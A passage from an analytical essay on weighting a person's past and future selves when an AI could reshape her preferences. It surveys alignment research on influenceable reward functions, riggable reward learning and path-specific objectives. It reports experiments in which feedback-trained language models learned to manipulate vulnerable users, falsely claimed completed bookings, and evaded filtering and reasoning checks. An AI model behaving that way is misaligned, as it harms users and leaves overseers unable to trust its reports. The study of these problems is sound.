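Nadia would be in the same position. After ten years she rates keeping the AI at 18 and ending the arrangement at 1, while her original self rated them at 2 and 6. If she gives no weight to her new values because the AI produced them, and none to her old values because they are past, both options score 0. The weights also sum to 0 when they should sum to 1, so she can't calculate a weighted average.

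If she gives all the weight to her original self, she should end the arrangement, by 6 to 2. But she would then be acting on the values of a self who no longer exists, against the strong preference of her current self. Pettigrew's answer, that Bill is only tempted, doesn't help Nadia, because her values really have changed. Cause-sensitive weights are therefore much easier to defend for the decision to start delegating than for the decision to stop.

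### What Nadia owes the self she would create

The shaped self will be a real person with real feelings, however she came to have them. Suppose again that Nadia now rates the delegated life 7, so she should delegate even if her later self has no weight. She can choose between two ten-year contracts. One ends by withdrawing the AI overnight. The other ends by withdrawing it gradually over a year, and costs slightly more. Her present self rates the life with the overnight ending 7.1 and the life with the gradual ending 7. Her shaped self would be distraught to lose the AI overnight and would rate that life −10, but would rate the life with the gradual ending 15. If the shaped self has no weight, Nadia should choose the overnight ending.

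That would be a callous choice. A defender of zero weight could reply that the shaped self can have no vote on whether to delegate and still have some claim on how Nadia treats her. Children have no vote on whether they are conceived, but their parents owe them care. On this view, the shaped self's delight gives Nadia no reason to create her, but her suffering gives Nadia a reason either to avoid creating her or to make her suffer less.

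We can build this into the average by giving the shaped self her usual weight of 0.4 but capping her utility for each outcome at the present self's. The 15 then counts as 7, and the −10 is unchanged.

| Option | Present self | Shaped self | Shaped self's utility as counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate, overnight ending | 7.1 | −10 | −10 | 0.3 |
| Delegate, gradual ending | 7 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
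| Do not delegate | 6 | – | – | 6 |

Nadia should now delegate with the gradual ending. In the original case, her shaped self's 18 counts as 2, so delegating scores 2 and she should refuse. The cap removes the reward for manipulation without ignoring harm that the shaped self might suffer. But it sets a low standard of care. If a third contract would raise the shaped self from 15 to 30 with almost no sacrifice, the capped rule would count that as no benefit, though a decent person surely would see one. The reply is most convincing as a claim against harm, and a fuller account would need to say what else Nadia owes someone whose delight doesn't count.

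An AI might also exploit this claim against suffering by making people so attached to it that the agony of losing it seemed a reason never to end the arrangement. But the claim is only to be spared the agony, and withdrawing the AI slowly might do that, so Nadia doesn't necessarily owe her later self the AI forever.

### Binding the later self

Nadia will want to renew the ten-year contracts when they end. If her present self insists on an ending that nobody can cancel, she takes away the option her later self would choose.

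Pettigrew calls this the binding problem and introduces it with an example of temptation. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He can install an app that logs him off after five. Many theorists of autonomy hold that removing people's options reduces their autonomy, especially if they would have chosen those options. By that standard, the app reduces the autonomy of the self who is online at five past one. But the whole person has planned his afternoon and carried out the plan, which looks like self-government.

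The verdict depends on whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the person made up of them. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the unit of autonomy. He considers saying that selves can be autonomous at a time and persons over a whole life, but this doesn't settle which kind of autonomy should take priority when they conflict. A self can last for years, so its autonomy isn't minor enough for the person to override easily. Pettigrew leaves all three problems open.

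Binding is easier to defend for the man with the app than for Nadia. By half past one his original preferences have returned and he is glad he installed it, so two of his three selves that afternoon approve. Nadia's original preferences may never return, and her later self might resent the ending for the rest of her life. But if nothing binds that self, the freedom to stop, which the process rule requires, does little for the Nadia who is deciding now, because a person who has come to love the delegated life won't use it.

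Regular breaks would be less severe than a fixed ending. Nadia could sign a contract that suspends the AI for six months after every two years and then lets her choose whether to resume. She would not permanently lose any option, and she could find out whether she can do without the AI before her attachment has had ten years to grow. Some of her later selves would still be miserable during the breaks. Under the capped rule their misery counts against the contract, so how often the breaks should come depends partly on how attached the AI makes her.

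## What an AI is led to do when its goal is a person's preferences over time

Once Nadia delegates many of her choices to the AI, someone has to give it a goal. Her weighted utilities seem an obvious one, because the AI would then choose as she would if she followed Pettigrew's rule. But the weights would also determine whether changing her raises the AI's score, whereas they only help her compare two lives when she uses the rule herself.

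Suppose Nadia's later self has a fixed weight of w. The AI can leave her to run her own life, or it can draw her into the delegated life and shape her to love it. Leaving her alone scores 6 and full shaping scores 2 + 16w, so the AI scores higher by shaping her whenever w is above 1/4. It has this incentive even if nobody tells it to change her, because her later approval counts towards its score.

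If the AI raises Nadia's liking for the delegated life by a fraction x of the full 16 points, that life scores 2 + 16xw. This rises with x at any weight w above 0, so shaping her fully always scores higher than shaping her partway. A low weight protects her less once she has delegated if the AI can't return her affairs to her, because the alternative to shaping is then a delegated life that she still rates 2. At a weight of 0.1, full shaping scores 3.6 and beats that alternative, although returning her affairs would have scored 6.

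Nadia compared two lives that she could describe, but the AI could compare every news feed and social calendar it was able to produce. If one of them would raise her utility for the delegated life to 102, the AI should choose it. Reducing the weight as value distance grows may change only how much shaping is best. With the formula 1/(2 + d²), the delegated life's score peaks at about 2.35 when d is about 1.4, so an AI that couldn't hand back control would aim to change her by that amount.

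### A model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a general model of the problem by extending the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an AI's task. At each step, the AI acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected total reward. Normally the reward function never changes. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

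In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original outlook.

| Bob's outlook | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by the outlook he has when the AI acts, starting with his original outlook. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories both times scores −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, showing them every time scores 100, and doing nothing scores 30. To maximize the total over three or more steps, an AI should therefore convert him, although he strongly objects at the start. It should always do nothing if only his original outlook counts, and always show him the theories if only his later outlook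 does. The paper calls a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

The paper argues that even if these numbers are right, concluding that the AI should convert Bob assumes we can compare his scores before and after the change and add up scores from different times, and that philosophers dispute both assumptions. It also considers letting Bob's objection grow with the number of steps, so that his later enthusiasm could never outweigh it. But if his original self could adjust his scores to get his way, his later self could do the same, and neither would have a reason to stop.

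The same numbers fit a case where influence seems much more welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other AI to convert Bob. Yet a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Pettigrew's rule with fixed weights has the same problem, since the values are 2, 6 and 18 in both Nadia's delegation and her training as a nurse.

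### Eight goals and the selves they favour

The paper compares eight goals for an AI that serves someone whose preferences change. Most of them resemble a way of setting weights, but the paper's model adds up scores for separate steps, whereas Pettigrew assigns utilities to whole outcomes. To compare the two, suppose that Nadia's numbers are her scores for each year, the arrangement lasts ten years, and the AI takes two years to change her preferences.

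| Goal | Whose values score the years | Closest weights | Score for shaping | Score for leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self alive in each year | In proportion to how long each self lives | 148 | 60 |
| Final reward | The last self | All on the last self | 180 | 60 |
| Initial reward | The first self | All on the first self | 20 | 60 |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | On selves who may never exist | 20 | 60 |
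| Constrained real-time reward | The self alive in each year, but the AI may not change her | None | Forbidden | 60 |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next year only | All on the current self | 2 | 6 |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer chooses | All on that self | 20 or 180 | 60 or 10 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | None | Forbidden | 60 |

Under real-time reward, shaping averages 14.8 a year, the same score that Pettigrew's rule gives when the later self has a weight of 0.8. The weight is 0.8 because the shaped self is alive for eight of the ten years. The AI can therefore increase that self's weight by changing Nadia sooner, and shaping earns more reward than leaving her preferences alone if it takes less than seven and a half years. The match with Pettigrew's rule is only approximate, because real-time reward scores each year only by the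 preferences Nadia has in that year. Pettigrew rejected this way of scoring a life in Aneri's case.

Final reward encourages influence even more strongly because the first self's preferences don't count. In Bob's case, it favors influence even when there is only one step, because his final self scores that step 100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it does nothing.

The paper shows that giving the first self all the weight can also reward influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to, and once he is a poet, he will hate it. An AI that uses his first self's values should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will then score every step −10. The same goal can also trap someone who starts out with bad values. An AI that first meets Bob as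 a conspiracy theorist should keep him one, and convert him back if he recovers. Asking him again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because he would ask to stay as he was. Similarly, if Nadia's AI took her values afresh whenever she renewed her contract, her shaped self would become the new first self.

A myopic AI plans only one step ahead, so it has no reason to spend two years changing Nadia. The paper proves that longer planning creates such a reason in a simplified setting, where a person has two possible sets of values and can't change back. If the average score per step is higher after the change than the best average without it, making the change earns more real-time reward over a long enough period, however much is lost at first. Nadia's average is 18 after the change and 6 without it, so a two-year change earns more once the AI plans three years ahead.

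But planning only a short way ahead can encourage other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a myopic recommender has an incentive to use it, while one that looks further ahead may not. The paper mentions this as one reason YouTube explored longer planning. However, a system that plans further ahead might learn how to make viewers addicted, which a myopic system could not do. Changing how far ahead a system plans therefore can't remove every incentive to influence people.

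Developers may adopt one of these goals without intending to. According to the paper, recommenders that learned from clicks over time came closest to real-time reward in 2024, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers also trained language models by having people compare finished answers. Someone who has read an answer may already have been persuaded by it, so the paper compares this training to final reward, or to myopic reward if each answer counts as one step. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, without which training would probably combine the preferences of people's different selves in a less orderly way, according to the paper.

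ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal for avoiding unwanted influence without forbidding all influence. The AI may follow a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that no other passing plan improves on for one self without being worse for another. No fixed weights can reproduce these vetoes, because a large enough gain to one self would outweigh another's objection. Nadia's present self would veto the delegated life. Suppose instead that the AI could teach her to manage money. Her present self would then score a self-run year 7 instead of 6, but her possible shaped self would score it 0.5 instead of 1. The AI may not teach her, even if it would never have created that shaped self, in which case Pettigrew's average would leave it out.

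ParetoUD permits only inaction in Bob's case, and constrained real-time reward does the same in most of the paper's examples. The paper suggests that if no action is clearly good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Privileged reward avoids this caution only if the developer already knows which self's values to use. That self may be an idealised one, better informed than the person will ever be, in which case no weighting of Nadia's actual selves would reproduce the goal.

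### Charging the AI for changes

A developer could penalize influence instead of forbidding it, subtracting more from the AI's score the further it moves someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose the penalty is λ for each point the AI adds to Nadia's liking for the delegated life. If it adds d points, delegating scores 2 + wd − λd, or 2 + (w − λ)d. In this case, the penalty has the same effect as reducing the later self's weight from w to w − λ.

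At a weight of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.2, the usual rise of 16 brings the score to 5.2, so the AI should leave Nadia alone. But a rise of more than 20 would make shaping worthwhile again. Only a penalty at least as large as the weight removes the reward for shaping altogether. A penalty that large would also stop the AI from suggesting that Nadia train as a nurse if she would never have thought of it herself, since her liking for that life would rise by the same 16 points. A developer who wanted the AI to teach people new interests would have to lower the penalty, which would also weaken the deterrent to manipulation.

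The penalty also depends on a forecast of how Nadia would have changed without the AI. If the developer uses her values today as the baseline instead, the AI can avoid the penalty by keeping her from changing. For example, it might hide an article about nursing that she would have found on her own.

Natural shifts reward uses such a forecast to score the AI's actions directly. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the closest precedents for this goal include 2022 work on recommender systems, which used random recommendations as a baseline. The goal lets people's values progress as they naturally would, but it would still push Derek into poetry. If the AI did nothing, he would keep his ambition, so the AI would score well by leading him into a life he would come to hate.

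### Removing the reward for changing her

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to let an AI pursue its task without gaining anything from its effect on people's preferences. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs may be an example.

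*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether an AI has an incentive to control something. It has one if, when it could choose its effect on that thing separately from its other effects, the choice would matter to its score. If Nadia's AI maximises her weighted utilities, it has an incentive to control her later values, because her later self gives the delegated life 18 if the AI has shaped those values and 2 if it hasn't. In a diagram of causes and effects, the AI's action affects its score along two paths, one through Nadia's later values and the other through her money and work. A path-specific objective counts only effects along the second path. To calculate it, the AI uses the values Nadia would have had after some default action, whatever it actually does.

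Farquhar and his co-authors illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes them into the river and collects 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can respond to changes that it has no reason to cause.

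For Nadia, the path-specific objective gives the same result as the replacement rule, so the AI should leave her alone. But the objective gives the AI no reason to avoid changing her by accident. Suppose it can arrange her week in two ways, which score 6.1 and 6 by her unshaped values, but the first also makes her dependent on the AI. It would choose the first, because her dependence doesn't enter the calculation. For the same reason, it would end her contract overnight if that were slightly cheaper, however distressed her shaped self would be.

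Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, path-specific training, is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulation in which recommenders chose articles for ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, and they drifted faster when a recommender predicted users' tastes well. The simulation assumed that seeing a topic makes people like it more, so it isn't evidence of how stable real preferences are. But it does show that an AI can keep changing people's preferences after developers remove its incentive to do so.

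Language models could also influence people without any incentive from their training goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) pointed out that these models might imitate manipulative writing in the internet text they learn from.

The calculation is also difficult. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally can't separate the effects that pass through someone's preferences from the rest. Developers need a simulation or further assumptions about how the person would have changed. For Nadia, they would have to estimate the values she would have had over ten years.

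### Learning her preferences without influencing them

So far the AI has known Nadia's utilities, but a real system would have to learn them, perhaps while already making decisions for her. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. If the child's goal became banking, being a banker would earn a reward of 10. If it became medicine, being a doctor would earn 1.

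If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor", they can choose their goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and his co-authors call such a learning process riggable. They show that an agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is sure to be worse by the standard of every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career the child pursues. Asking the father would then be better for either goal. But the child still asks the mother, because her answer leads to the banker goal, which earns 9 after the penalty, while the father's answer leads to the doctor goal, which earns only 1.

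Nadia's AI would face a similar choice if it could decide when to ask what she wants. If it asks now, she will prefer to run her own life, which she rates 6. If it shapes her preferences first and asks later, she will prefer the delegated life, which she rates 18. An AI that maximizes her rating under whichever preferences she reports should therefore wait to ask.

One safeguard is to require that the AI's actions not change the goal it expects to learn. Armstrong and his co-authors call this unriggability and show that it isn't enough. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the coin falls, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. The chance of each goal stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should still make the swap, because its goal would then be to lose,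 and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. In the same way, an AI serving millions of people could change which people want to delegate while keeping their proportion constant, and a check on average preferences would miss the change.

The stricter requirement is that the learning process be uninfluenceable. The goal then depends only on facts the AI can't affect, and the AI's actions can only help it discover them. In the career example, this holds if the parents are certain to agree, because the AI gets the same answer whichever one it asks. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Farquhar and colleagues describe this method as learning the goal from what would have happened if the AI had not acted, and treat it as a special case of their own approach.

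For Nadia, the AI could learn from answers that she sealed before it started, or from an estimate of what she would want without it. Either method would remove the AI's reward for influencing her answers. But learning her preferences works like ordinary discovery only if there is a fixed fact to discover, such as the one true utility function that Pettigrew rejects. Without such a fact, the developer has to decide which self's preferences the AI should learn. Sealed answers would favour her present self, and an estimate of her life without the AI would favour a self who may never exist.

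### Language models trained on users' ratings

We can work out from Nadia's numbers when an AI would gain by shaping her preferences, but not whether training can find ways to influence people in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones.

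Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement. In another setting, users asked it to book tickets, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. The model learned to claim it had made the booking or to discourage them from travelling. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

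In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. When the researchers changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did, the model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful wishes while giving most of the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before training. Someone like Nadia could therefore be one of the few people a model influences this way, and a test of the model's average behaviour might not reveal it.

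The remedies they tried had mixed results. Even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell very little, although the model did better on standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because when asked to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

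Training on ratings given straight after an answer puts almost all the weight on the self who has just read it. But in these experiments, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. The setting closest to preference shaping involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues built that good experience into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. Most conversations had only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not noticeably increase harm, so the experiments could not test whether longer planning makes influence worse.

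They argue that real ratings need not closely resemble the simulated ones, since it would be enough for a small minority of people to reward harmful answers. Later studies of real users by Cheng and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues make this more plausible, because people tended to rate flattering answers and potentially harmful conversations more highly. Training on such ratings would reward some of the behaviour seen in the simulations. But neither study trained a model on its users' ratings and then followed those users to see whether their lasting values had changed.

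## Whether the aggregation is circular

An AI that maximises Nadia's weighted utilities can change those utilities, and it can also change the weights if they depend on how much it has shaped her. The calculation can therefore look circular, as though scoring the options required already knowing which one scores highest. This objection differs from self-validation because a self-validating option has a definite score, even if that score is a poor guide to what she should do, whereas a circular calculation may have no answer or several.

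The complaint that the aggregation is circular could mean any of three things. The first is that the values used to judge a choice depend on that choice. The second is that the selves may disagree about the weights, and settling the disagreement seems to require further weights. The third is that the AI may shape Nadia's preferences according to weights that depend on how much it shapes them.

### Values that depend on the choice

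Economists face a similar difficulty when they judge an economic system by preferences that the system influences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the length of the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held so firmly to the assumption that preferences are fixed. But he adds that the rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

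Pettigrew's rule relies on that kind of knowledge, because each state already includes the utilities of every self in it. Nadia can therefore score each option without knowing which will score highest. Her choice affects the utilities, which affect the scores, but the scores don't affect the utilities. This is still true if the weights depend on value distance, because the two selves' utilities determine that distance.

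Certain regret doesn't make the calculation circular either. Cheragh will regret her choice whether or not she writes her novel. Suppose she now values having written it at 8 and not having written it at 5. If she writes it, her standards will rise, and she will value having written it at only 4 and not having written it at 6. If she doesn't write it, her values will stay the same. With equal weights on her present and future values, writing scores (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and not writing scores 5, so she should write the novel even though she will regret it.

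The calculation would be circular if the later self's utilities depended on the score. Suppose Nadia trusts the rule so completely that if she gives the delegated life a score of n today, her later self's utility from it will be 2n. With equal weights, the true score is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2n = 1 + n, so any number she writes down is too low by 1. If the later self's weight is 1/4 instead, the true score is 1.5 + 0.5n, which equals n when n is 3. A circular calculation can therefore have exactly one consistent answer, or none. Nadia's original case isn't circular, because the AI would change her in the same way whatever score she wrote down.

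### When the selves disagree about the weights

Suppose Nadia's present self thinks her own weight should be 0.7 and her later self's 0.3. After ten years of delegation, her later self thinks the weights should be 0.2 and 0.8. The delegated life scores 6.8 on the present self's weights and 14.8 on the later self's. Nadia could average the two proposals, but she would then need to decide how much each self's proposal should count. If the selves disagreed about that too, she would need weights for their views about those weights, and so on without end. Pettigrew raised the same problem for people who try to resolve a conflict between preferences by consulting higher-order ones.

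His own theory avoids the regress because the present self sets the weights, much as a chief executive can consult the shareholders without also asking them how much weight to give their answers. But if we think the later self should help set her own weight, we need another way to stop the regress.

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed a method that might do this. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012) explain and assess it in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*. Each member of a group divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, including themselves, according to how much they respect each person's judgement. Everyone then replaces their opinion with the average of everybody's opinions, using the weights they assigned. If they still disagree, they average again with the same weights. Under fairly weak conditions, their opinions and the effective weights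 behind them converge.

In Nadia's case, the present self revises the later self's weight to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45, and the later self revises it to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7. Each further round halves the gap between the two figures.

| Rounds of averaging | Later self's weight, according to the present self | Later self's weight, according to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
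| 1 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The selves end with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the delegated life scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 18 = 11.6. We can find the limit without going through the rounds. The later self's final weight, v, must equal the average of the weights the two selves give her, with each self's opinion counted at its own final weight. So v = 0.3 × (1 − v) + 0.8 × v, which gives v = 0.6. In general, if the present self gives the later self a share a, and the later self gives the present self a share b, the later self's final weight is a/(a + b).

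The method therefore stops the regress, but it favours whichever self concedes less. If Nadia's AI makes her later self claim all the weight, b is 0 and a/(a + b) is 1, however small a is. The present self's share of 0.7 falls to 0.49 after one round and 0.343 after two, and eventually approaches zero. Her later self would then have all the weight, so any utility above 6 for the delegated life would be enough, and the AI would hardly need to make her love it. Nadia could prevent this only by giving her later self no share, but then neither self would ever move and the method would produce no agreement.

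Less extreme opinions can also reverse her decision. Suppose the present self would set the shares at 0.9 and 0.1, so that delegating scores 3.6 on her own weights. If the later self still says 0.2 and 0.8, its final weight is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 1/3, and delegating scores about 7.3.

Repeated averaging also undoes weighting by closeness of values. Martini and colleagues mention that the shares could measure how far two people's values agree. If Nadia uses the formula 1/(2 + d) and the distance d is 16, each self gives the other a share of 1/18. Because the distance is the same in both directions, a and b are equal, and both selves end with a weight of 1/2. Delegating then scores 10. Weighting by closeness was supposed to protect Nadia from a later self with very different values, but that self gets half the weight at any distance.

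Martini and colleagues doubt that the method is a good way to settle disagreements about facts. After one round, a person has already taken the others' opinions into account, so repeating the step may count the same evidence twice. They also find no good reason to prefer this kind of average to others, such as a geometric one. One reply is that each round uses a different kind of expertise. The first set of shares might record who knows the subject, the second who is good at recognising experts, and the third who is good at recognising people who can recognise experts. Martini and colleagues answer that nobody could keep track of so many levels, and that judgements at the higher levels are less reliable and should count for less. This is also a fair objection to the regress about Nadia's weights, because she may have a view about how much her later self should count, but she probably has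 none about how much her later self's opinion of her own opinion should count.

Martini and colleagues think the method works better for disagreements about values, where accuracy isn't the aim. Their example is a group of friends choosing where to have dinner. The shares can express how much each friend cares about satisfying the others, and repeating the step makes sense because the friends still want to agree after one round. If one friend holds out for a Thai restaurant, the others learn that she feels strongly about it and can reasonably give way. She might instead be holding out because she doesn't care what the others want, but Martini and colleagues don't think this makes the procedure less rational.

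For Nadia, it does matter why the later self holds out. The 18 in Pettigrew's average already reflects the strength of her preference. If her stubbornness also gives her a larger weight, the rule counts that strength twice. The AI may also have caused the stubbornness. And the friends want to agree with each other, whereas Nadia's selves never meet, so her present self would have to carry out the whole procedure alone, using her prediction of what the later self would say.

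Lehrer argued that someone who refuses to average treats everyone else's opinion as worthless, which is dogmatic. Martini and colleagues reply that this argument applies only to people who have already accepted the model. Nadia adds that a person can give someone's wishes a weight of 0.3 without giving them 30% of the say over what that weight should be. Parents do this when they take account of a child's wish to stay up late but decide for themselves how much it should count. Similarly, a self can count in the average without being able to increase her own weight.

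### When the weights respond to shaping

A more serious circularity arises if Nadia's weights and the AI's behaviour depend on each other. The two models below illustrate this with Nadia's numbers, but they are new and don't come from Pettigrew.

Let x be how far the AI draws Nadia into the delegated life and shapes her to love it, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose her present self values the resulting life at 6 − 4x and her later self values it at 6 + 12x. With no shaping, both give it 6, as they do the self-run life. With full shaping they give it 2 and 18, as before. If the later self's weight is w, the score is:

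(1 − w) × (6 − 4x) + w × (6 + 12x) = 6 + (16w − 4) × x

The AI should therefore shape Nadia completely if w is above 1/4 and not shape her at all if w is below 1/4. If w is exactly 1/4, every amount of shaping scores 6.

Suppose now that the later self's weight is 0.4 × (1 − x/2), so that it falls as the AI shapes her more. This could happen if Nadia discounted values that the AI had produced. The developer has to announce a weight before the AI acts, and wants it to match the weight that the formula gives afterwards. Announcing either 0.4 or 0.2 fails, because the AI's response changes the weight. If the developer announces 0.4, the AI shapes Nadia completely (x = 1) and the formula gives 0.2. If the developer announces 0.2, the AI leaves her alone (x = 0) and the formula gives 0.4.

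The only consistent pair is a weight of 0.25 and an x of 0.75, for which the formula gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.25. But at that weight the AI is indifferent between all amounts of shaping, so it has no reason to choose 0.75. If it chose any other amount, the announced weight would be wrong, and if the developer announced 0.26 to be safe, the AI would shape Nadia completely. The AI could instead choose at random, with a 3/4 chance of complete shaping and a 1/4 chance of none. The formula's weight would then average 0.25, but its weight for Nadia's actual later self would be 0.2 if she was shaped completely and 0.4 if she was not shaped at all.

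If the weight rises with shaping, the trouble is that there are too many answers. Suppose the formula is 0.1 + 0.4x. A weight might rise like this if the developer gave each self a share in proportion to how long she lived, since the shaped self would live longer the faster the AI worked. If the developer announces 0.1, the AI leaves Nadia alone and the formula gives 0.1. If the developer announces 0.5, the AI shapes her completely and the formula gives 0.5. Both announcements come true, so their accuracy can't tell the developer which to make. (A weight of 0.25 is also consistent if the AI happens to choose 0.375, but again the AI has no reason to.)

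Pettigrew's rule doesn't require an announcement, because weights can depend on the state. The AI can score each amount of shaping using the weight that amount would produce. Under the falling weight, the score is 6 + 2.4x − 3.2x², which is highest when x is 0.375. Under the rising weight, it is 6 − 2.4x + 6.4x², which is highest when x is 1.

| Amount of shaping (x) | Falling weight | Score | Rising weight | Score |
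|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.375 | 0.325 | 6.45 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 10 |

Each rule now has one answer, but the AI shapes Nadia under both. Under the falling weight, it stops at a life that her present self values at 4.5, although she could have had one that her present self values at 6. The falling weight limits how far the AI shapes her, but the AI still gains by starting. That reward would disappear only if the later self's weight were 1/4 or less when x is 0.

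The result under the rising weight may also depend on how the AI searches. As x increases, the score first falls from 6 to about 5.8 when x is 0.19, and doesn't return to 6 until x reaches 0.375. An AI that tried only small changes and kept those that raised its score would therefore never begin to shape her, while one that could foresee the effect of larger changes would shape her completely.

A weight that changes abruptly can leave the AI without a best option. Suppose the later self keeps a weight of 0.4 as long as x is below 0.5 and loses all of it at 0.5. The score rises towards 7.2 as x approaches 0.5, then drops to 4. Whatever amount of shaping the AI picks below 0.5, a slightly larger amount still below 0.5 scores higher. In practice, the AI would stop just short of 0.5, so the lack of a best option matters less than the incentive to shape Nadia as much as the rule allows.

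### Ratifiability

Decision theory has examples of choices that undermine themselves in much the same way as the announced weight. In one, by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will wait in the predicted city. These predictions are nearly always right. If the man decides to stay in Damascus, his decision is evidence that Death will be there, so he would rather go to Aleppo, but deciding to go to Aleppo gives him the same reason to stay in Damascus.

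The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a decision ratifiable if the chosen option still looks at least as good as the others once the person takes into account that they have chosen it. The man has no ratifiable decision unless he can choose his city at random in a way that Death can't foresee. The developer has a similar problem with the falling weight, since announcing 0.4 or 0.2 gives it a reason to withdraw the announcement. The rising weight is more like a choice with two ratifiable options.

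The comparison also explains why state-indexed weights remove the problem. When the man chooses, Death has already made the prediction, and the man can't change it. An announced weight is also set before the AI acts, and the AI's action can't change it. A state-indexed weight is an effect of the AI's action, not a prediction, so the AI can include it when comparing options. The man can't do the same, because going to Aleppo wouldn't change where Death is.

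Jeffrey's test concerns changes in a person's beliefs while their values stay the same. We could invent a similar test for changes in values, which an option passes only if the self it produces prefers it to the alternative. Both of Nadia's options would pass and neither of Cheragh's would, so the test would not select a single option for either of them. The aggregate utility rule does not require the resulting self to prefer the chosen option, so it can select one for each of them.

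### When improvements lead back to the start

A person whose preferences keep changing might also move from one life to another, each time preferring the new one, and end up back in the first. Von Weizsäcker's main result concerns when this can happen.

Von Weizsäcker assumes that a person's preferences depend on their own past consumption. If someone consumes the same basket of goods for long enough, they settle into the preferences that the basket induces. He calls preferences adaptive if, whenever a person used to basket x prefers basket y, they would still prefer y to x after getting used to y. People with adaptive preferences may come to like what they have, but they never regret a move they wanted to make. An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before it, according to the preferences that the earlier basket induced. His first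 theorem is that if preferences are adaptive, under certain conditions no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point.

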